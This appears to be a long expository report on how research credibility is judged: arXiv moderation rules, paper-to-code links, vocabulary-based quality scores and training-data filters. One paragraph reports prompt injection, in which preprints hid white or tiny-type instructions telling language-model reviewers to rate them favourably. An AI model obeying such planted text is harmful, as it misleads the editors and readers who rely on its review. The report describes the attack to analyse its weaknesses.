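Some endorsers set higher standards. Monperrus, who publishes a protocol for people seeking an endorsement, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review for basic scientific soundness. But an endorsement covers a subject area rather than a single paper, so the author's later papers in that area don't need to pass the same review.

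Each submission then goes to moderators, who are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They check that it looks like a scholarly paper, belongs in its category and would interest researchers there. They can decline work that lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarised or falsified material, or is only a course project or a research proposal. arXiv's policy doesn't require them to rerun an analysis or check a proof.

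Moderators can also move a weak paper to a "general" category, which Scientific American describes as a catch-all often filled with research of dubious quality. A program that only checks a README for an arXiv address would miss this warning.

arXiv assigns an identifier to a paper that has passed moderation when it announces the paper, and never backdates it, according to the help page *Availability of submissions*. The identifier starts with the year and month of the announcement (2610 for October 2026), so a reader can work out roughly which rules applied to the paper.

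arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record, and considers requests to remove one only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. It can withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but the link still opens, as with the MIT preprint. Nor does a working link show whether the paper later passed peer review. Authors can add a journal reference to the arXiv record, and a reader who follows it to the journal learns much more than the link alone could show.

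### What gets past the moderators

Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that moderation is more "career review" than peer review. An experienced moderator could usually tell at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. This worked as long as outsiders found it hard to imitate a field's writing.

Ginsparg's son showed how easy it had become to imitate a research paper by asking a language model on his phone how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The model wrote a complete paper, with figures and references, in under five minutes and without being given any technical content. It also explained how to submit the paper to arXiv and advised registering with an institutional email address.

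Moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day now receive fluent papers with flaws in their arguments that only careful reading reveals. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023. With the same number in September 2026, each would have had about 200 submissions to handle that month.

Singh reports that arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable but has climbed sharply since 2023, mainly because of new submitters. The number of papers that arXiv holds for closer review has risen even faster, according to CERN Courier (2026). Other servers may be stricter or attract worse papers. The engineering server engrXiv, for example, declined roughly half of its submissions, according to its *wrap of 2025* (2025).

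Suppose 20 of every 100 submissions are sound, and moderators accept 19 of those and 64 of the 80 unsound ones. Then 19 of the 83 accepted papers are sound, or 23%, barely more than the 20% among submissions. If the moderators accepted the same 19 but only 31 of the unsound papers, they would decline half of all submissions, as engrXiv does, and 38% of the accepted papers would be sound. To do that, they would have to recognise most of the unsound papers, which is hard without checking the results.

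arXiv's moderators miss even some faults that don't require expertise to detect, including most invented references. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier of several cases in which unaffiliated people had named a whole research collaboration as authors without telling it. A program that reads the author list of such a paper would credit it with the collaboration's reputation.

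In 2025, people discovered arXiv preprints that contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, for any language model reviewing the paper to judge it favourably. A person would see nothing unusual on the page, but software that extracts text from the PDF would pass the instructions to the model with the rest of the paper. The same trick could mislead an endorser who screens drafts with a language model.

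### How the rules have tightened

| Date | New rule | What a link shows as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers must first pass peer review | A journal or conference has accepted the paper |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer suffices for a first submission | A newcomer has a further tie to the field |
| May 2026 | Authors risk a one-year ban for unchecked AI output | The authors had more to lose by carelessness |
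| 1 October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month | Little about any single paper |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the rule that makes the biggest difference to what a link shows. Since October 2025, arXiv has required peer review before submission for computer science review articles and position papers, which a language model can produce without new experiments. A link to a recent computer science review therefore implies that it has passed peer review, but a link to an ordinary research paper doesn't. A program would need to know a paper's type and date to make this distinction.

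The endorsement rule ended the shortcut that the language model had recommended to Ginsparg's son. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Jones (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. Institutional addresses were a poor test because, as Singh points out, alumni and people with hospital affiliations can have them. According to arXiv's page on *endorsement math*, mathematics authors can still get an automatic endorsement, but they need both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted.

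The ban applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model wrote. Examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said that after the ban, authors must get their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. Sigurðsson later said that this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

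In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomed arXiv's ban as a measure against paper mills. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few cases, careless authors will have little reason to change.

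The ban also mainly punishes people who leave obvious traces. An author who looks up every reference and deletes the model's remarks can still submit a paper with a worthless argument.

### The monthly limit and its critics

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Singh gives about 26,000 for September 2025, so most of the increase after September 2024 came in the second year. The endorsement rule didn't stop the growth, though submissions might have risen faster without it.

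Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write enough papers to overwhelm the moderators, who dealt with the exceptions individually. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

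Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv also reports that more papers are very narrow in scope and more authors split one study into several articles.

Avasthi (2026) argues that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should act against that group. The limit also applies to a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards it, so one moderator's doubtful decision can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather arXiv built better automated checks and handled papers faster when they come with their data and code.

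Avasthi also notes that submissions had already doubled between 2016 and 2024 without a crisis. This is a weaker argument, because that doubling took eight years and the latest took two. The growth was very uneven, however. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, by Avasthi's account, yet the limit covers every field. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.)

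The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. But to submit 20 papers a month, a mill now needs ten accounts, each with its own endorsement, where one might have been enough before.

In October, the first month under the limit, submissions rose 4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A single month can't show whether the limit works, especially as October was also the busiest month of 2023. The total can also keep growing if more people submit, even if nobody submits more than two papers.

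The limit matters to readers mostly when a paper has no arXiv link. A productive author may have a sound paper that isn't on arXiv yet because they submitted two others first. The limit does little to make an existing link better evidence of quality, unless moderators use the time they save to read more closely or authors submit only their best work.

### Links between papers and code

Anyone can earn the invented scorer's point for an arXiv link by pasting a famous paper's address into a repository's README, without the authors' knowledge. A link from the paper to the repository is harder to fake, because only the paper's authors can add it.

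| Link | Who can add it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Repository to paper | Any repository owner | The owner knows of the paper |
| Paper to repository | The paper's authors | The authors directed readers to that address |
| Both directions | The authors and the owner, who may be the same people | The paper and the code probably belong together |

Honest repository owners also link to other people's papers. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (Carlin and Rainer, 2025) summarises a study by Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues of 20,000 GitHub repositories that cited academic papers, usually in the README. More than half implemented methods from other people's papers, and 40% cited the owners' own research. A program that treated every linked paper as a description of the repository's own code would be wrong for more than half of these repositories.

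A useful automatic check would work as follows:

1. Find the arXiv identifier in the README.
2. Open the paper and extract every repository address in it.
3. Confirm that one of them leads to this repository, allowing for a change of name.

A repository that fails shouldn't get credit for the paper, but failing is not evidence of dishonesty. Someone who carefully reimplements a published method should cite it, and the paper's authors may never hear about the new code. The new code could also contain mistakes that the original did not, so the paper's quality is weak evidence of the code's quality.

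The check would also miss many genuine pairs. Another study that Carlin and Rainer cite found that only one in five arXiv papers contained a GitHub address by 2021. Garijo and colleagues looked for two-way links in 14,000 papers from arXiv's software engineering section and found 1,400. Hata and colleagues found cases in which people had written the paper and owned the repository but had not linked the two.

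Dead links cause further errors. Escamilla and colleagues collected links to code-hosting sites from 2.6 million articles and found that about 94% still worked. Carlin and Rainer found far more problems in the official list of software from publicly funded British research, where 45% of 8,988 entries had no link or one that their program could not open. Some of these links probably failed because the sites block automated visitors, so a checking program should record a failed link as unknown rather than as missing code.

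An old link can also lead to the wrong code. Carlin and Rainer warn of "repojacking", in which an attacker takes over a repository address that its owner has given up. The paper still links to that address, so if the attacker links back to the paper in the new README, the repository would pass a two-way check. A program could guard against this by comparing the repository's history with the date of the paper.

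Even a genuine two-way link only connects a paper with its code. Once arXiv has accepted a worthless paper, its author can link it to broken code, and the code back to it, in a few minutes.

### Who is left out

A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement. Someone without academic colleagues has to find related papers on arXiv, look up which of their authors can endorse, and write to a stranger. arXiv tells people not to send these requests to many endorsers at once. The January 2026 rule ended a formal privilege for people with university email addresses, but they still have the advantage of knowing endorsers.

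arXiv mainly serves physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields, and may decline papers that fit none of its categories. A scorer that recognises only arXiv links would give nothing to a biologist who uses bioRxiv or a legal scholar who uses SSRN. It would also miss research that appears only on blogs and forums, as some AI safety work does.

In November 2025, arXiv announced that authors who write in other languages would have to include an English version with new submissions, and it later specified that this version must come first. Idrissi calls the rule "effectively a soft ban on non-English scientific publishing" and objects that arXiv is too casual about the quality of translations.

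The peer-review requirement for computer science review articles and position papers also makes it harder to publish an unpopular argument quickly. An author can't post a position paper in arXiv's computer science section if reviewers have rejected it, even if the reviewers were wrong.

Richardson observes that in computer science and AI, having a paper on arXiv can be a "status-conferring accomplishment". If employers or search tools treat it as one, people who can't get an endorsement lose that status as well as a convenient place to post their work, and people with weak papers have a stronger reason to get them onto arXiv.

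## Similarity of vocabulary to trusted research

The invented scorer gives its last point to any README whose words resemble those of trusted research. An author who can't get an arXiv endorsement can still earn this point, because nobody else has to approve their choice of words. To award it, a program needs a reference corpus, which is a set of texts that its designers assume to be good, such as published papers or Wikipedia, and a way to measure how closely a new text resembles them.

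### Four ways to compute similarity

One method compares how common each word is in the reference corpus with how common it is elsewhere. Suppose three words have these probabilities:

| Word | In trusted text | Elsewhere | Ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theorem | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | +2.3 |
| reward | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | +1.6 |
| click | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

Each of these is a likelihood ratio, so if words occurred independently of one another, the ratio for a whole text $x$ would be the product of its words' ratios. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

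$$\ln w(x)=\ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{raw}}(x)}=\sum_i \ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{raw}}(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word, $p_{\text{target}}$ is its probability in the reference corpus and $p_{\text{raw}}$ is its probability elsewhere. "Reward theorem reward" has a ratio of 5 × 10 × 5 = 250, or about 5.5 in log units. "Theorem reward reward" scores the same, because word order doesn't affect the product. Neither phrase makes a claim. The score depends on topic and style but not on argument, so a proof with a fatal error can score as well as a correct one.

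*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio to choose training text for language models. Its method, DSIR, also counts pairs of neighbouring words, so word order has some effect, but leaving the pairs out lowered the average result on eight tests by only 0.26 points. To save computation, DSIR sorts words and pairs into 10,000 buckets, so unrelated words can share a bucket and therefore a ratio. It then draws documents at random, favouring those with a higher $w(x)$.

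Because the log score is a sum, it depends on length. Pasting "reward theorem reward" twice instead of once raises the score from 5.5 to 11. The words in ordinary web text have negative logs on average. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the score of a typical web document therefore falls as the document grows, so DSIR favours short ones. Dividing the score by the number of words reduces this bias.

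A fastText classifier, named after the free software that trains it, learns from examples instead. Developers give it some documents labelled as good and others labelled as ordinary, and it learns which words and word pairs distinguish them. For a new document, it outputs the probability that the document belongs with the good ones. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show how the score of such a quality classifier relates to the ratio. An ideal classifier that saw equal numbers of both kinds of document would give

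$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(x)+p_{\text{raw}}(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{1+w(x)}$$

"Reward theorem reward" would get 250/251, or 99.6%. This formula ranks documents in the same order as $w(x)$, though real classifiers only approximate the formula.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on the reference corpus predicts a text of $n$ words:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{\text{target}}(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

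A lower perplexity means a closer resemblance. A model that used only the single-word probabilities above would give "reward theorem reward" a perplexity of about 79 and "click click click" a perplexity of 1,000. Real models predict each word from the words before it, so they would also penalise the strange word order. But perplexity ignores how common the words are in other text. If "of" has a probability of 0.03 in every kind of text, "of of of" gets a perplexity of 33, lower than "reward theorem reward", even though its log ratio is zero.

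The remaining method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two such lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A crude embedding counts how often "theorem", "reward" and "click" occur in a text. "Reward theorem reward" becomes (1, 2, 0). A trusted text that reads "theorem reward theorem" becomes (2, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity between them is 0.8. "Click reward click" becomes (0, 1, 2), and its similarity to the trusted text is only 0.2. Trained embedding models use hundreds of coordinates and can place texts close together when they express related ideas in different words.

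### The choice of embedding model

A paper's nearest neighbours depend heavily on the embedding model. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, gave ten models the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers. The models largely agreed on which disciplines were close to one another. But within a single discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average only about eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. In a search of 400,000 papers from all disciplines and periods, they shared about four.

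In another comparison, the amount of text mattered about as much as the choice of model. Giving a model only a paper's title replaced 70.7% of the paper's 25 nearest neighbours, and switching models replaced 68.8%.

A repository scorer that looks for a close match with any trusted paper could therefore score the same paper differently after a routine software update. Treny Ortega chose many of the models because earlier maps of science had used them, so newer models might produce results more similar to each other. Those results could still be wrong, though, because models can share an error.

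### What quality classifiers pick up

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier works mainly by rejecting bad text, although designers usually hope it will find text like the reference corpus. The classifier scores a document by the ratio of its probability of appearing in the reference corpus to its probability of appearing on the ordinary web. Suppose document A is ten times as likely as document B to appear in the reference corpus, but 200 times as likely to appear on the ordinary web. B's ratio is then 20 times as high as A's, so B ranks first even though A is more typical of trusted text. In some of the team's experiments, models trained on the top-scoring web text answered more benchmark questions correctly than models trained on unfiltered text, but predicted the reference corpus worse.

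A very low score may therefore be a good reason to discard a page as spam, but a higher score is much weaker evidence that one competent paper is better than another.

Classifiers also learn accidental features of the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one classifier using OpenOrca, a set of questions and answers that are shorter than typical web pages, as the reference set, and it gave higher scores to shorter text. Changing the mix of lengths in OpenOrca didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when the ordinary web pages used in training were short too. A classifier trained with a different reference set, KnowledgePile, didn't have this bias.

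Format can have the same effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training data, trained a classifier on answers to instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of data and examined documents it had given a 0% chance of being good. Many were well written and informative, and probably scored low because they were news articles or other text not in question-and-answer form. Conversely, *Gaperon* (2025) found that the *DataComp-LM* classifier put every sample from two standard sets of test questions in its top 5%. A careful research paper has neither format, so its score may reflect its format more than its content.

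### Whose writing passes as high quality

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Its reference corpus was Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers, which let them compare scores with census data about each school's area. These are some of the differences they estimated while holding other measured features constant:

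| Difference | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion article about Trump and the election instead of food | +35 |
| Opinion article about sports instead of food | +25 |
| Twice as many words | +9 |
| Use of "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| School in an area with twice the home values | +1 |
| School in an area with 17 points more college graduates | +1 |
| School in a county with 14 points more urban residents | +1 |

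The social differences are individually small but add up between a rich city and a poor rural county. Together with the other school features in the analysis, they explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores, so the filter is a poor detector of wealth. It is even worse at detecting qualities a reader might want. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and those of unreliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

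They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the essay question, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than those on the baseline question.

Longer texts scored higher here, whereas the classifier trained on OpenOrca gave higher scores to shorter ones. What counts as "quality" therefore depends on the reference corpus the designer chooses.

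### New subfields and borrowed words

A reference corpus contains research that people already trust, which puts a new subfield at a disadvantage. Suppose its members have coined a term that is still five times as common in blog posts as in published papers. Each use then subtracts 1.6 from the log score, and a paper that uses the term ten times needs seven uses of "theorem" to offset this. The paper that introduces an idea is likely to be penalized most, because later papers benefit once designers add the new vocabulary to the corpus.

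Words borrowed from another field can raise or lower the score. In the example above, "click" lowers it by 2.3 points, which helps remove advertisements but would also penalize a paper on click chemistry each time the term appeared. Click chemistry is a way of joining molecules that won its inventors the 2022 Nobel prize in chemistry. A shop's page about its loyalty scheme would gain points for "reward". Counting word pairs helps if "click chemistry" is common enough in the reference corpus, and a good embedding model can use the surrounding words to distinguish the meanings. Both remedies work less well for new combinations of fields.

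### Non-native writers and cautious writers

Language models that review papers also respond to style, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic English, and another pair expressed the same claims with more or less confidence. Six other models then reviewed the reworded papers.

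The native version won 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and no model showed a statistically significant preference. Both versions were grammatical and publishable, so this reassuring result doesn't cover papers with language mistakes. Human reviewers may be harsher. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary experimental evidence that people rated abstracts lower when the same content was written in non-native-like English.

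Confidence had a much larger effect. The confident version won 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. For 21.0% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one, and for 2.8% it would have done the reverse.

The cautious versions, however, changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Making a normal paper sound more confident would therefore raise its score little, while a paper that hedges heavily for good reason could score much lower.

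Language models make rewriting easy, which helps people who used to struggle with English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that after researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions began using these models, their output rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% to 46%.

A program that rejects papers for sounding machine-written could take this benefit away. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that AI detectors can wrongly flag formal, non-native or heavily edited academic prose. An honest author could then lose points whether or not they polished their English.

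### Imitation before language models

People could fake academic vocabulary long before ChatGPT. In 2005, three MIT students released SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with random computer science terms and adds graphs and references. A conference accepted a SCIgen paper that year. In 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE removed more than 120 nonsense papers after the computer scientist Cyril Labbé found that SCIgen had generated them.

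A SCIgen paper is like a full-length version of "reward theorem reward". It would score well on single words, but anyone in the field who reads a page can see that it makes no sense. Labbé found the papers with his own similarity measure, because their word frequencies were suspiciously close to those of known SCIgen papers. An unusually close match can therefore be a warning, as in the earlier example of extremal Goodhart.

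A vocabulary score would work well against some paper-mill articles, because they contain phrases that trusted papers almost never use. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described "tortured phrases" in journal articles, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". These probably came from software that swaps synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism checks. The score would work badly against a mill that used a language model, because the model would produce the usual terms.

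Text similarity also helps machine-learning conferences assign reviewers, using software that favours people whose earlier work closely matches the submission. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) tested whether an author and a reviewer could collude to exploit this. On data from the NeurIPS 2023 conference, they could move the reviewer from 101st place to the top five about 92% of the time. Readers complained more often about the coherence or consistency of manipulated abstracts, but they also complained about some honest ones, so a complaint alone wouldn't prove cheating.

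The conference platform has since added safeguards, and at least one major conference has used them. The attack changed who would judge the paper without requiring any change in its quality, and the choice of reviewer could matter more than a few points on a quality score.

### Rewriting at almost no cost

Language models can now imitate academic style without SCIgen's nonsense or the paper mills' odd synonyms. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how style affects quality classifiers by having a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score rose on all three classifiers. On FineWeb-Edu, which rates how educational a page is from 0 to 5, it rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6–7% of the pages crossed the usual threshold for inclusion only after the rewrite.

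Some of those pages may have deserved their higher scores, because a clearer page can teach more, and the rewriting model may also have changed some facts. But scores rose in all 26 subject areas, including science, which already scored among the highest. FineWeb-Edu was trained on another language model's ratings, which seem to have been generous. On 100 documents, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

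Researchers use language models widely. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequency that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers and *Nature* journals. These figures are more than two years old. They also include honest editing, so they measure how common the tools are, not how many people use them to game credibility proxies.

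### How far style and quality have come apart

Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing went with lower quality only among manuscripts that their detector flagged as written with a language model's help. Among the rest, complex writing still went with a higher chance of publication. They found the same split in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. A reader who can't tell which papers had a model's help therefore doesn't know which relationship applies to a given paper.

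The study can't show that the models caused the reversal, because researchers with weak results may have relied more on the models. It measured the quality of preprints by whether they had been published by June 2024, which gave recent work little time to appear.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asked whether reviewers had noticed. If complex wording stops predicting high scores, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. To tell which, Zheng used reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 that one family of language models had written in early 2025, always with the same prompt. The reviewing standards were therefore the same for every year's submissions, so any change in how well complex wording predicted these scores would have to come from the papers.

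The table shows how much the review score changed, in standard deviations, between an abstract with a typical amount of each feature and one at the 90th percentile.

| Feature and reviewer | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long general words, human reviewers | +0.075 | +0.002 |
| Long general words, fixed model | +0.109 | +0.094 |
| Varied sentence length, human reviewers | +0.045 | +0.052 |
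| Varied sentence length, fixed model | −0.020 | −0.001 |

Human reviewers stopped rewarding long words, but long words still improved the model's evaluations almost as much as before. This fits the theory that people discount a signal once it becomes easy to produce, though the timing fits less well. The benefit with human reviewers was already close to zero in 2020, recovered somewhat, and fell again for the 2023 conference, a year before long words became much more common in submissions, so language models may explain only part of the change. The study covers one conference and measures style only in abstracts.

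An automated judge that learned from old human scores could keep rewarding long words in the same way. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, found signs of such a preference in a study of 99,277 British journal articles. In many fields, long, complex abstracts were more closely related to ChatGPT's quality scores than to expert scores. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine papers, words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with expert scores. Those expert scores were Thelwall's own estimates, but the pattern also held for official departmental averages. The study didn't test whether lengthening the sentences would raise ChatGPT's scores.

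None of this means that a paper written with a model's help is probably bad. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that such writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found that social and behavioural scientists whose writing showed signs of AI use published more, but not generally in better journals. If journal placement reflects quality, the tools helped people finish more papers without making the typical paper much better or worse.

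### Whether reviewers should ignore the writing

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers should mostly disregard prose, because they must now assume that every submission is well written. This is sensible advice about polish and length, but it goes too far if it includes clarity. Reviewers can't check a method that the paper doesn't explain, and a fluent model can still leave out an essential step.

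Readers who stop trusting the writing also need another way to choose what to read. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this problem mathematically, with authors who differ in reputation, defined as the probability that their research is correct, and readers who have limited attention. As the cost of writing falls to zero, the share of papers that readers verify also approaches zero, and they use a paper only if its author's reputation is above a fixed threshold.

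Real readers have other options, including automated checks of the content. But as writing tools make good prose much easier to produce and therefore less informative, Kusumegi and colleagues also expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions. Unknown researchers would then no longer be able to earn a careful reading by writing well.

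## Filtering training data by metadata and quality scores

Developers of language models choose among far more documents than any editor does. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Most of that text comes from the web, often through a free archive called Common Crawl. One copy of the archive, from before 2023, holds 240 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Nobody can check that much text for accuracy, so developers filter it with proxies that are easy to compute.

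### From the raw pool to the training set

For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. The filter used strictly metadata, because it relied on readers' approval of a link and ignored the page's text.

Later developers mostly used quality classifiers, which score pages by their resemblance to a reference corpus. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) lists some of these corpora. OpenAI's corpus for GPT-3 included the Reddit-approved pages, while Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites as references for LLaMA. A classifier can score pages that no Reddit user ever saw, but it is easier to game because a page doesn't need people's votes, as it did to get into GPT-2's training set. To pass LLaMA's filter, it only had to read like something Wikipedia cites.

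Those pipelines are now history. A more recent open one produced DCLM-Baseline, a dataset from the DataComp-LM project of 2024. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied that pipeline and some of its parts to a random sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
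| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The first three filters mostly remove spam, broken pages and non-English text, although the English filter also removes sound research in Portuguese. Only the classifier in the last row selects for resemblance to trusted text. Together with deduplication, it discards five-sixths of what the simpler rules kept.

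Pipelines for code also use web addresses to select pages. For *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to find code-related pages in Common Crawl. On sites where it selected more than 10% of the pages, they marked the code-related sections by hand. Pages in the question section of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, for example, then counted as code-related even if the classifier had missed them. The address is a reasonable proxy for a page's topic, but it doesn't show whether the answer on the page is right.

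For scientific papers, a language model can score the whole document. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* scores arXiv papers this way, then selects by subject to produce the stricter of its two training sets. This step kept every paper from the smaller subject groups but only the highest-scoring ones from the larger groups, mainly computer science, physics and mathematics. It cut 356,000 papers to 220,000, and a computer science paper could be dropped with a score that would have been high enough in a smaller field. The pipeline also removes reference lists and citation markers, so a model trained on the result doesn't learn whom the papers cite. The experiments compare two ways of presenting the same papers, so they don't test whether the scores picked good ones.

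### Keeping only code with stars

Some early collections of code included only repositories with enough GitHub stars. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this filter in *SantaCoder* by training two models of 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on Python, Java and JavaScript. One was trained on all the available files, the other only on files from repositories with at least five stars. The filter cut the data from 268 gigabytes to 83.

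HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems with automatic tests. The first two rows show the share of problems each model solved within 100 attempts, and the last row shows how often it restored a deleted line of code exactly. In each cell, the first figure is for all repositories and the second is for those with five or more stars.

| Test | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
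| HumanEval | 35% → 30% | 33% → 30% | 36% → 31% |
| MBPP | 54% → 49% | 64% → 59% | 67% → 63% |
| Deleted line | 64% → 54% | 61% → 57% | 42% → 37% |

The star filter made the model worse on all nine comparisons. The filtered model did slightly better on only one other test in the paper, which involved describing Python functions in words, perhaps because Python made up more of its data.

The stars filter removed over two-thirds of the files, so the model may have done worse because it had less data to learn from. Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the gap on HumanEval appeared early in training, when the amount of data should have mattered little. Two filters based on the files' contents, one removing near-duplicates and the other removing code with too few or too many comments, gave small gains on most tests. They also removed much less data, so comparing them with the stars filter is not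 entirely fair.

Huang and colleagues repeated the star test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the model trained on all the files again did better. The model trained on starred files had a lower training loss, meaning that it predicted its own training data more accurately. Their explanation is that starred code is better but less varied, and a map of the files' embeddings did show that the filter had narrowed the range of code. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The lower loss could come from cleaner code, more uniform code or both, and separating these effects would require changing the variety of the data while keeping its quality the same.

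Fake stars probably contributed little to the filter's failure. SantaCoder's data dates from 2022, two years before fake-star campaigns peaked, so most of the stars were presumably genuine.

OpenCoder still uses stars for the smaller job of choosing among duplicate files, where it keeps the copy with the most stars and the latest changes. Nearly 75% of the files the team collected were exact copies of others, and for these the choice doesn't affect the code. Among near-copies, however, an altered version could displace a sound original if its repository had more stars.

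### Keeping only highly cited papers

The citation-count test in *Four Shades of Life Sciences* is much weaker evidence than the star tests because it didn't involve pretraining a language model. It used a classifier trained to tell scientific articles from popular health writing, alternative medicine and disinformation. The classifier's best overall score (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.980 when the scientific examples were the 10% most cited articles and 0.982 when they were chosen regardless of citations. When the classifier could read more of each text, the best scores were 0.979 and 0.992, respectively.

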